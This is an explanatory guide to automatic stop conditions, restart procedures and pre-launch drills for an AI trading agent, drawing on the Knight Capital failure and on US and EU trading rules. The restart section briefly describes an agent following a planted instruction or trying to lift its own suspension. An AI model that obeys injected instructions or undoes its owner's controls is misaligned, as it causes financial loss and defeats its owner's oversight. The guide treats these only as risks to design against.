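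A stolen key is the only case in which the owner should cancel sell orders as well as buy orders, because the thief may have placed them. Revoking the key may not cancel orders already sent with it, so the owner has to check the broker's list of open orders. If the thief has filled the account with a thinly traded share, the owner should avoid selling it all at the market price, since the thief may have been the main buyer. Smaller orders with a minimum price are safer, even if some don't fill.

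The automatic response must work at night, when the owner may be asleep. If the account has no debt or short sales, cancelling purchase orders and keeping positions is safe enough until morning. An account with debt or short sales needs a written plan for reducing its positions that sets the order of sales and the minimum prices.

### Could authorities stop all AI trading at once?

Suspending one account doesn't stop other agents. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the possibility of a market-wide stop. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents responded alike to the same trigger, they could make prices more volatile in a crisis.

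The Bank is experimenting with simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many traders copy or match one another. Its partners are Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. Breeden said the work could explore whether agents' goals should include public policy objectives, and whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

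That is a question for research, and the speech doesn't propose a rule, a trigger or an authority to operate the switch. Seers, in the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, took the speech as a sign that the Bank now saw a need for AI-specific rules. The speech itself was more cautious, saying that more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability "may be needed". In April, the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's view that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

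Exchanges pause trading when prices move too far, but those pauses might miss a crash caused by agents. Wang and Saxena added a version of the US rule that pauses trading in a large share when its price moves too far from its average over the past five minutes. The pause never triggered in 300 runs with the fake headline, because the agents' sales arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. It did trigger in the outside crash, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

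A market-wide stop would also affect people who were trading sensibly. FIA argues that exchanges should interrupt trading sparingly because a pause can interfere with finding the right price. A stop limited to AI agents would avoid some of that harm, but the exchange or broker would have to know which orders came from agents. An agent that trades with its owner's ordinary login would be hard to identify.

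During some trading pauses, the exchange accepts new orders and cancellations but matches no trades, so the owner of a suspended account can cancel an unwanted buy order before trading resumes. During others, the exchange accepts no orders. The policy service should therefore treat an order as working until the broker confirms its cancellation.

### Restarting the agent

The agent must not be able to lift its own suspension. If it misread a message or followed a planted instruction, the same fault could lead it to conclude that the problem was over. An attacker could also plant an instruction to restart. Restarting should therefore require a login that the agent can't read or use, with a second factor such as a code on the owner's phone. A restart request from the agent can contain useful information, but its account of what happened isn't evidence that the fault is gone.

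Before live trading begins, the owner should name the people who may authorise a restart. For a private account, the owner and one deputy are enough. A firm needs someone other than the trader, because the trader may be keen to resume. If the broker also blocked the account, the owner's restart shouldn't override that block. FIA likewise says that a trader with access to an exchange's kill switch shouldn't be able to undo the broker's decision.

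Before restarting, that person has to bring the policy service's records into line with the broker's:

1. Match every order at the broker to an approval. An order without one may mean that someone has the key.
2. Find out whether each working order filled, partly filled, was cancelled or is still in the market.
3. Compare the number of shares in each position and the cash balance.
4. Recalculate exposure, turnover and daily loss from the corrected figures.

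Partial fills are easy to miss. Suppose the agent had three open buy orders, each for 10 shares at $200, when the policy service suspended it. The broker cancels two, but 6 shares of the third fill before the cancellation arrives. If the policy service records all three as cancelled, it understates exposure by $1,200, and the agent could later exceed the $12,000 cap by that amount.

Trading firms can make this comparison continuously with a drop copy, a near-real-time report from the exchange that lists fills and may include rejections and cancellations. The report comes from a separate source, so it can reveal errors in the firm's own system. A private owner can use the broker's order history and statement instead, though these may lag behind the market.

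The agent may still be faulty after the records are corrected. Wang and Saxena recommend saving a copy of its memory and model state after a crash, replaying the day with clean data to find the corrupted information, and isolating doubtful memories until someone has checked them. These steps are just as useful after an order in a forbidden symbol. If the agent saved a planted instruction in its notes, restarting it with those notes could produce the same order within minutes. The owner should save a copy of the notes before deleting them, because they are evidence.

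The researchers also recommend restarting with less risk. In the example account, the owner could halve the order cap to $2,000 and the turnover cap to $50,000 for the first day, which would still allow most of the agent's usual trading. If the agent triggers the same stop condition again that day, the owner should return it to paper trading until the cause is clear.

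## Why stop conditions are fixed and tested before live trading

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in a program that sent customers' orders to the market. Knight had warning messages, a position limit and senior staff who saw the positions growing, but nothing that stopped the program automatically. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to code the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

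### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had last used in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting code to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

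In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code on its eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but didn't send this information to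 the router.

Knight could have found the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The unwanted positions built up in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit almost immediately. But the limit wasn't connected to any control that could block orders. Knight's main risk screen sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, so staff had to notice problems themselves. The screen also showed positions without their limits and fell behind when volumes were high. Senior staff saw a large position building but couldn't quickly tell where it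 came from, because the account also held positions from other sources.

The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers also still had Power Peg, so more customer orders activated it and the problem got worse. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

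### The argument for deciding in advance

The case for fixing stop conditions before live trading has four premises:

1. A faulty program can lose money faster than a person can decide what to do.
2. People who are losing money are poor judges of how much more to risk.
3. A limit works only if it is connected to something that blocks orders, and only a test can show that it is.
4. A threshold chosen after a loss can be set to excuse that loss.

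Knight is strong evidence that losses can grow faster than people can decide how to respond, but the agent in the example account is far slower. It places an order about every 20 minutes, so an owner who was watching could often step in. A fault could make it much faster. At the maximum rate of one order every ten seconds, an agent buying $4,000 of shares each time would reach the $100,000 turnover cap in four minutes. An owner who is asleep or in a meeting can't respond within four minutes, or even within four hours. For a small account, the likelihood that nobody is watching is therefore a stronger reason to set stop conditions in advance than the speed of losses.

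The claim about poor judgement is plausible, but the link to trading agents is indirect. Investors tend to sell winning shares too soon and hold losing ones too long, which economists call the disposition effect. An owner who is reluctant to sell a losing share may be just as reluctant to suspend an agent that might win the money back. But the two decisions are different, and some owners will suspend too quickly. The FIA guide addresses a similar conflict of interest at trading firms by recommending that staff independent of trading manage position limits where possible. The other premises would justify fixed limits even for an owner with perfect judgement.

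A limit has to be connected to a block that stops trading when the limit is exceeded. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no such control. Knight's compliance review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A private owner who writes "$2,400 a day" in a spreadsheet has the same kind of limit as Knight's $2 million, because neither is connected to a block.

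An owner who sets a loss limit after losses begin can easily choose one that justifies what he already wants to do. Suppose the example account has no written loss limit and is down $2,600 at 1 p.m. The owner could decide that the proper limit is 3% of the account, or $3,000. He could count only completed trades, on which the loss is perhaps $900, or measure from the start of the month and find that the account is still ahead. Each choice sounds reasonable and lets the agent keep trading. If the loss reaches $3,100 by 2 p.m., he can pick another rule. An owner who already distrusts the agent could instead pick a limit of $2,000 to justify switching it off.

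Setting the threshold in advance, rather than after a loss, also gives the owner a prediction to check. The $2,400 limit should stop a healthy agent about three times a year, allowing for fat tails. If those stops were unrelated, four or more in the first three months would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Four stops would therefore give the owner good reason to check both the agent and the $800 estimate of volatility, though they wouldn't prove that the agent was faulty, because bad days come in clusters.

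### Faults that nobody foresaw

No list of stop conditions will include every fault. Knight could hardly have written a rule about Power Peg, since nobody there realised that it could still run. But a limit on position size would have worked without anyone knowing the cause. Limits on loss, exposure and turnover are useful because many different faults lead to the same few results.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to learn this. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, set it to stop quoting after a trade, and added a test-data check to a list. It didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for different reasons.

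For events that no rule covers, the owner and a deputy need a manual stop that either can use without giving a reason. The EU sets a similar standard for trading firms. According to ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, a firm should be able to immediately withdraw all its orders, or any group of them, with a single decision.

A manual stop still needs someone to notice the problem. An agent that trades badly but loses no more than the market may not trigger a daily or cumulative loss limit. Only a person comparing its results with a simple alternative, such as an index fund, would notice the poor trading.

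### Thresholds that go out of date

A limit that suits the account today may not suit it in a year, so each limit needs a review date. The example account's owner reviews every limit once a quarter, or sooner if the account's value changes by a fifth or the agent gets a new model. If a review is more than a week late, the agent is suspended. Otherwise, an owner could keep trading for years with limits based on 60 days of paper trading.

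Reviews can weaken a limit gradually. If the owner raises the $2,400 loss limit by 5% every quarter, it reaches about $3,550 after two years, although no single change looked important. The owner should compare each new limit with the original one as well as the last one. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) similarly warns firms that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It says firms should consider retesting after changes such as altering a threshold or the logic of a kill switch, replacing a data supplier, or retraining a machine-learning component.

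Between reviews, the owner can tighten a limit at any time but can't loosen one during the trading day. Loosening includes raising a cap, adding a symbol to the allowlist, or adding a host to the list of permitted destinations. Restarting the agent on the same day it reaches the daily loss limit also counts, because the restart would set a new starting value. In the example account, the agent could then lose another $2,400, making the real limit for the day $4,800, so a restart has to wait until the next trading day.

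Professional firms have more freedom. The compliance consultancy ACA Group, in *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*, says that US brokers should document changes to their controls during the day, which implies that such changes are allowed. EU rules let a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it. A private owner has no risk department to check such decisions, so a ban is the nearest substitute.

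The ban delays a bad decision without preventing it, because the owner can raise the limit just after the close while still upset about the loss. Requiring the deputy's agreement would help. In turbulent markets, an agent that is working properly could reach the $2,400 limit on one day in four. The owner would then have to choose between a looser limit and frequent suspensions, a choice that can't be settled by a rule written in calm conditions.

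### The cost of false stops

At the illustrative rates for the example account, a healthy agent would be suspended needlessly about six times a year. The daily loss limit causes about three of these suspensions, and contact with unknown hosts causes two or three. Forbidden symbols and oversized orders together cause fewer than one. At $50 per suspension, the total cost is about $300 a year, not counting outages of the policy service.

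The yearly loss from false stops is 0.3% of the account, and about 4% of the yearly profit of an agent that makes $30 a day. But it is more useful to compare the agent with what the money would earn without it. If the agent beats an index fund by only $300 a year, the false stops cancel out that advantage. Loosening the limits would be a poor remedy, since an advantage that small doesn't justify the risk of a serious fault.

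Paper trading can remove some harmless causes in advance, but it won't reveal those that appear only with real money, such as a broker refusing an order that its simulator accepts.

### The case for leaving the decision to a person

FIA argues that a kill switch should be a last resort, used only after someone has judged that other actions have failed or aren't feasible. It says a kill switch may be redundant if traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate pre-trade controls. It recommends an alert when a customer approaches a daily loss or position limit, so that the broker and customer can discuss what to do before the limit is breached.

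This advice is mainly about the kill switch, a broader control used in different circumstances. At a futures firm, a kill switch could cancel hedges. FIA also assumes that qualified people are at their desks. In the example account, a suspension cancels only purchases and leaves the shares alone, and a mistaken one costs about $50. FIA does support automatic suspension on a smaller scale, in its rule on repeated executions.

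The disagreement is therefore about how much harm a mistaken stop does and who is available to decide. FIA's approach makes more sense for an account that depends on constant hedging and has someone on duty throughout the trading day. Such an account could use automatic rejection and alerts for most events, and automatic suspension only for clear failures such as a stolen key. The example account's owner has no trading desk to discuss an alert with, and the agent could do considerable damage before he read it.

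### What the law requires, and of whom

The main US law is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first penalty under the rule. The nearest EU equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving the EU.

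| Duty | US brokers under Rule 15c3-5 | Investment firms under RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker as a whole | Before an algorithm starts, limits on the number of instruments and venues, on orders, and on positions |
| Erroneous orders | Block orders outside set price or size limits, and duplicates | Block orders outside set prices, or with an unusually large value or volume, and cap the number of messages |
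| Forbidden securities | Block orders in securities that a customer is restricted from trading | Block orders from a trader known to lack permission for the instrument |
| Emergency stop | Not listed as a separate control | Be able to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |
| Regular review | At least once a year, with certification by the chief executive | Yearly self-assessment, stress test and test of emergency arrangements |

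The US rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to prevent these problems, so an erroneous order getting through doesn't necessarily mean the broker broke the rule. The SEC's case against Knight was about missing and unconnected controls, and would have been much weaker if a well-tested block had failed once instead. The rule on restricted securities doesn't turn a customer's private allowlist into a legal restriction. If the owner of the example account permits 60 shares, the broker has no duty under this rule to reject the 61st.

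RTS 6 comes closer to a stop condition written in advance. A firm must set limits before an algorithm starts, test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, and have a designated person authorise its release. The firm must then monitor the algorithm in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. It must also be able to shut the algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions.

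Supervisors have found that firms follow these rules unevenly. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined 10 firms that trade with their own money. All 10 had adequate pre-trade controls, but some hadn't clearly recorded who was responsible for them, and testing at some firms covered too few market scenarios. In 2024, ESMA followed up a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets with a joint review by national supervisors. The review found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and weren't always robust.

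ESMA's 2026 briefing is guidance and creates no new law. According to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends adding soft ones. Firms should also record how they chose each limit, using quantitative data, and collect statistics on how often it triggers. On AI, ESMA says algorithms should be explainable, but CMS notes that many AI tools may not meet this standard.

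The EU rules still apply when a person approves an order, because ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer chose the order's price, timing or quantity. If a firm relies on an outside supplier's algorithm, it must be able to suspend that algorithm without the supplier's consent. A private owner whose agent runs on an AI company's servers would be wise to insist on being able to do the same.

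FINRA, which supervises US brokers, added a section on trends in generative AI to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to The Decoder, FINRA's concerns include agents that act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or make decisions that are hard to follow. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the measures that FINRA wants brokers to consider before using agents: monitoring what systems and data an agent can access, defining when a person must oversee it, logging its actions and decisions, and restricting what it can do. The list doesn't include numerical limits.

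### What the law leaves to a retail customer

Almost none of these duties apply to a private person running an agent. Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a copy of the US rule, defines market access mainly as access through exchange membership or a subscription to an alternative trading system. A retail customer normally trades through a broker, so the duties fall on the broker, whose limits may be far too high to protect that customer's savings.

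The EU places most of the responsibility on the firm too. A firm that lets clients send orders to an exchange under the firm's trading code must apply its own pre-trade controls to those orders, and only the firm may be able to change those controls. If the client isn't a regulated investment firm, ESMA holds the firm providing access solely responsible for compliance. Ordinary retail accounts don't usually have this kind of access.

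The rules are less clear when a customer's agent creates an order and an ordinary broker executes it. ESMA says that when one market participant's algorithm starts an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is engaged in algorithmic trading and must comply with RTS 6. A broad reading could include brokers that accept orders from customers' agents. But the passage doesn't mention retail customers, and CMS considers it unclear how the principle would work in practice.

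The rules therefore don't require a retail customer to do any of the following:

- set a daily loss limit or write an allowlist
- test the agent or its stop conditions before using real money
- monitor the agent while it trades
- have a working manual stop
- review the limits every year

Customers still bear the losses. The Decoder reports that Robinhood holds customers responsible for all their agents' trades, including those the agents make without asking them. Laws against market manipulation also apply to private traders.

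### The stop conditions for the example account

The thresholds in the table are illustrative and apply only to the $100,000 example account. A "standard stop" suspends the agent and cancels its unfilled buy orders, but leaves its sell orders and shares in place. Whoever restarts the agent must first reconcile the policy service's records with the broker's.

| Event | Data source | Threshold | Action | Who may restart |
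|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order for a real instrument outside the allowlist | Pre-trade check's log | 1 order | Reject; standard stop | Owner or deputy |
| Oversized purchase, rejected | Pre-trade check's log | 1 above $12,000; or 3 above $4,000 in a day; or 1 above $4,000 on each of two trading days in a row | Standard stop | Owner or deputy |
| Purchase that would take one symbol above $12,000, rejected | Pre-trade check's log, with the broker's positions and working orders | 5 in one symbol in a day, or 1 after an oversized order in that symbol the same day | Standard stop | Owner or deputy |
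| Daily loss | Account value from the broker | $2,400 since the last 4 p.m. close | Standard stop | Owner or deputy, on the next trading day |
| Attempt to exceed the turnover cap | Broker's fills and working orders | Any order that would take the day's total above $100,000 | Reject; standard stop | Owner or deputy, on the next trading day |
| Oversized purchase reaches the market | Broker's order reports | 1 purchase above $4,000 | Standard stop; owner sells any amount above the $12,000 cap | Owner and deputy together, after repairing the check |
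| Agent contacts an unknown host | Proxy log | 1 contact with a host on neither list | Standard stop | Owner or deputy |
| Broker's server fails its identity check, or an order gets a redirect | Log of the program that sends orders | 1 event | Standard stop | Owner, after asking the broker |
| Unapproved build | Hash of the agent's files | 1 mismatch | Standard stop | Owner, after approving or replacing the build |
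| Someone else uses the broker key | Broker's reports compared with approvals; broker's access log | 1 order without an approval, or 1 use from an unknown host | Suspend, revoke the key and cancel everything | Owner and deputy together, with a new key |
| Policy service lost | Pre-trade check's timer | 30 seconds since the last successful request, or at once if replies conflict or are outdated | Standard stop | Owner or deputy |
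| Review of limits overdue | Date stored with the limits | More than 7 days late | Standard stop | Owner, after the review |
| Manual stop | Owner's or deputy's login | Any use | Standard stop, with an option to cancel everything | Owner or deputy |

Some rules reject orders without suspending the agent. They cover orders whose symbol matches no instrument, orders sent less than ten seconds after the previous one, and orders that would trade against the agent's own.

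### A drill before launch

Before live trading starts, the owner triggers every event in the table in paper trading and times the response. A small test program can send a forbidden order through the same connection the agent uses. The drill shouldn't rely on asking the language model to break a rule, because the model might refuse and leave the check untested.

1. Set up the paper account with some shares, two unfilled purchases of $2,000 each, and one unfilled sale.
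2. Trigger the event and record the time.
3. Keep sending ordinary $2,000 purchases every ten seconds.
4. Record when the pre-trade check accepted its last order and when the broker confirmed that it had cancelled each purchase.
5. Confirm that the sale is still in the market, unless the event requires cancelling everything.
6. Try to restart the agent with its own login, which should fail.
7. Restart it with an authorised login after comparing the records.

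For most events, the suspension should take effect in less than ten seconds. The rate cap limits the agent to one order in that time, so a delay within the target adds at most $4,000 of purchases. The two waiting purchases can also fill before the broker cancels them, adding another $4,000. If cancellations regularly take more than a few seconds, the owner should reduce the number of orders the agent can have waiting.

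Each threshold needs tests just to either side of it. A purchase of $4,000 should go through and one of $4,001 shouldn't. To test the loss limit, the owner can feed made-up prices to a test copy of the valuation program and check that the agent keeps running at a loss of $2,399 and stops at $2,400. Repeating this test with a $5,000 deposit halfway through the day will show whether the program counts deposits as profits.

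Some of the other events need more preparation:

| Event | How to trigger it | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown host | Have the agent's machine contact a harmless site that the owner controls | The proxy blocks the connection and the agent is suspended |
| Stolen key | Use the paper account's key on another machine to order one share far below the market price | The broker rejects the order, or the comparison of records finds it; the key stops working |
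| Policy service crash | Switch the service off | No order accepted 30 seconds or more after the last successful request |
| Policy service freeze | Keep its connection open but block all replies | The same as for a crash |
| Outdated policy | Restore an older copy of the limits | The permission ends at once |
| Unapproved build | Change one word in the agent's prompt | The agent is suspended before its next order |
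| Manual stop | Have the owner and then the deputy use it from a phone away from home, once with the agent's machine switched off | No new orders, and purchases cancelled at the broker |

The manual stop will probably be the slowest. If the owner takes six minutes to see the alert, find his phone and log in, a faulty agent could reach the turnover cap before he stops it. The drill should also confirm that someone reads the alerts, since nobody acted on Knight's 97 emails.

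The owner can add a test of heavy traffic, based on the EU rule that firms must test their systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months. If the agent's busiest day in paper trading had 35 orders, the test would send 70. These orders should be small enough to stay within the turnover cap, or the cap will suspend the agent before the test finishes. The FCA found that some firms also test their algorithms on data from periods of market stress. The owner of the example account could reuse the historical prices that helped set the loss limit for a similar test.

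Paper trading will make some response times look shorter than they are in live trading, because a simulator may confirm cancellations faster than a real market. The firms that the FCA reviewed dealt with the gap between simulation and live trading by starting with small pilot trades and examining them closely. The example agent could likewise begin with $10,000 in the account and orders of one share, while the owner repeats the manual stop and the cancellation test with real orders.

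Running the same script hundreds of times adds little, since software that passes once will usually pass again under identical conditions. Repeating the drill is more useful after a change, such as a new threshold, agent build, language model or broker interface. Knight did not retest Power Peg after changing it in 2005. If any event in the drill fails to stop the agent, the owner should keep the agent in paper trading, repair the fault and run the whole drill again, because a repair to one check can break another.
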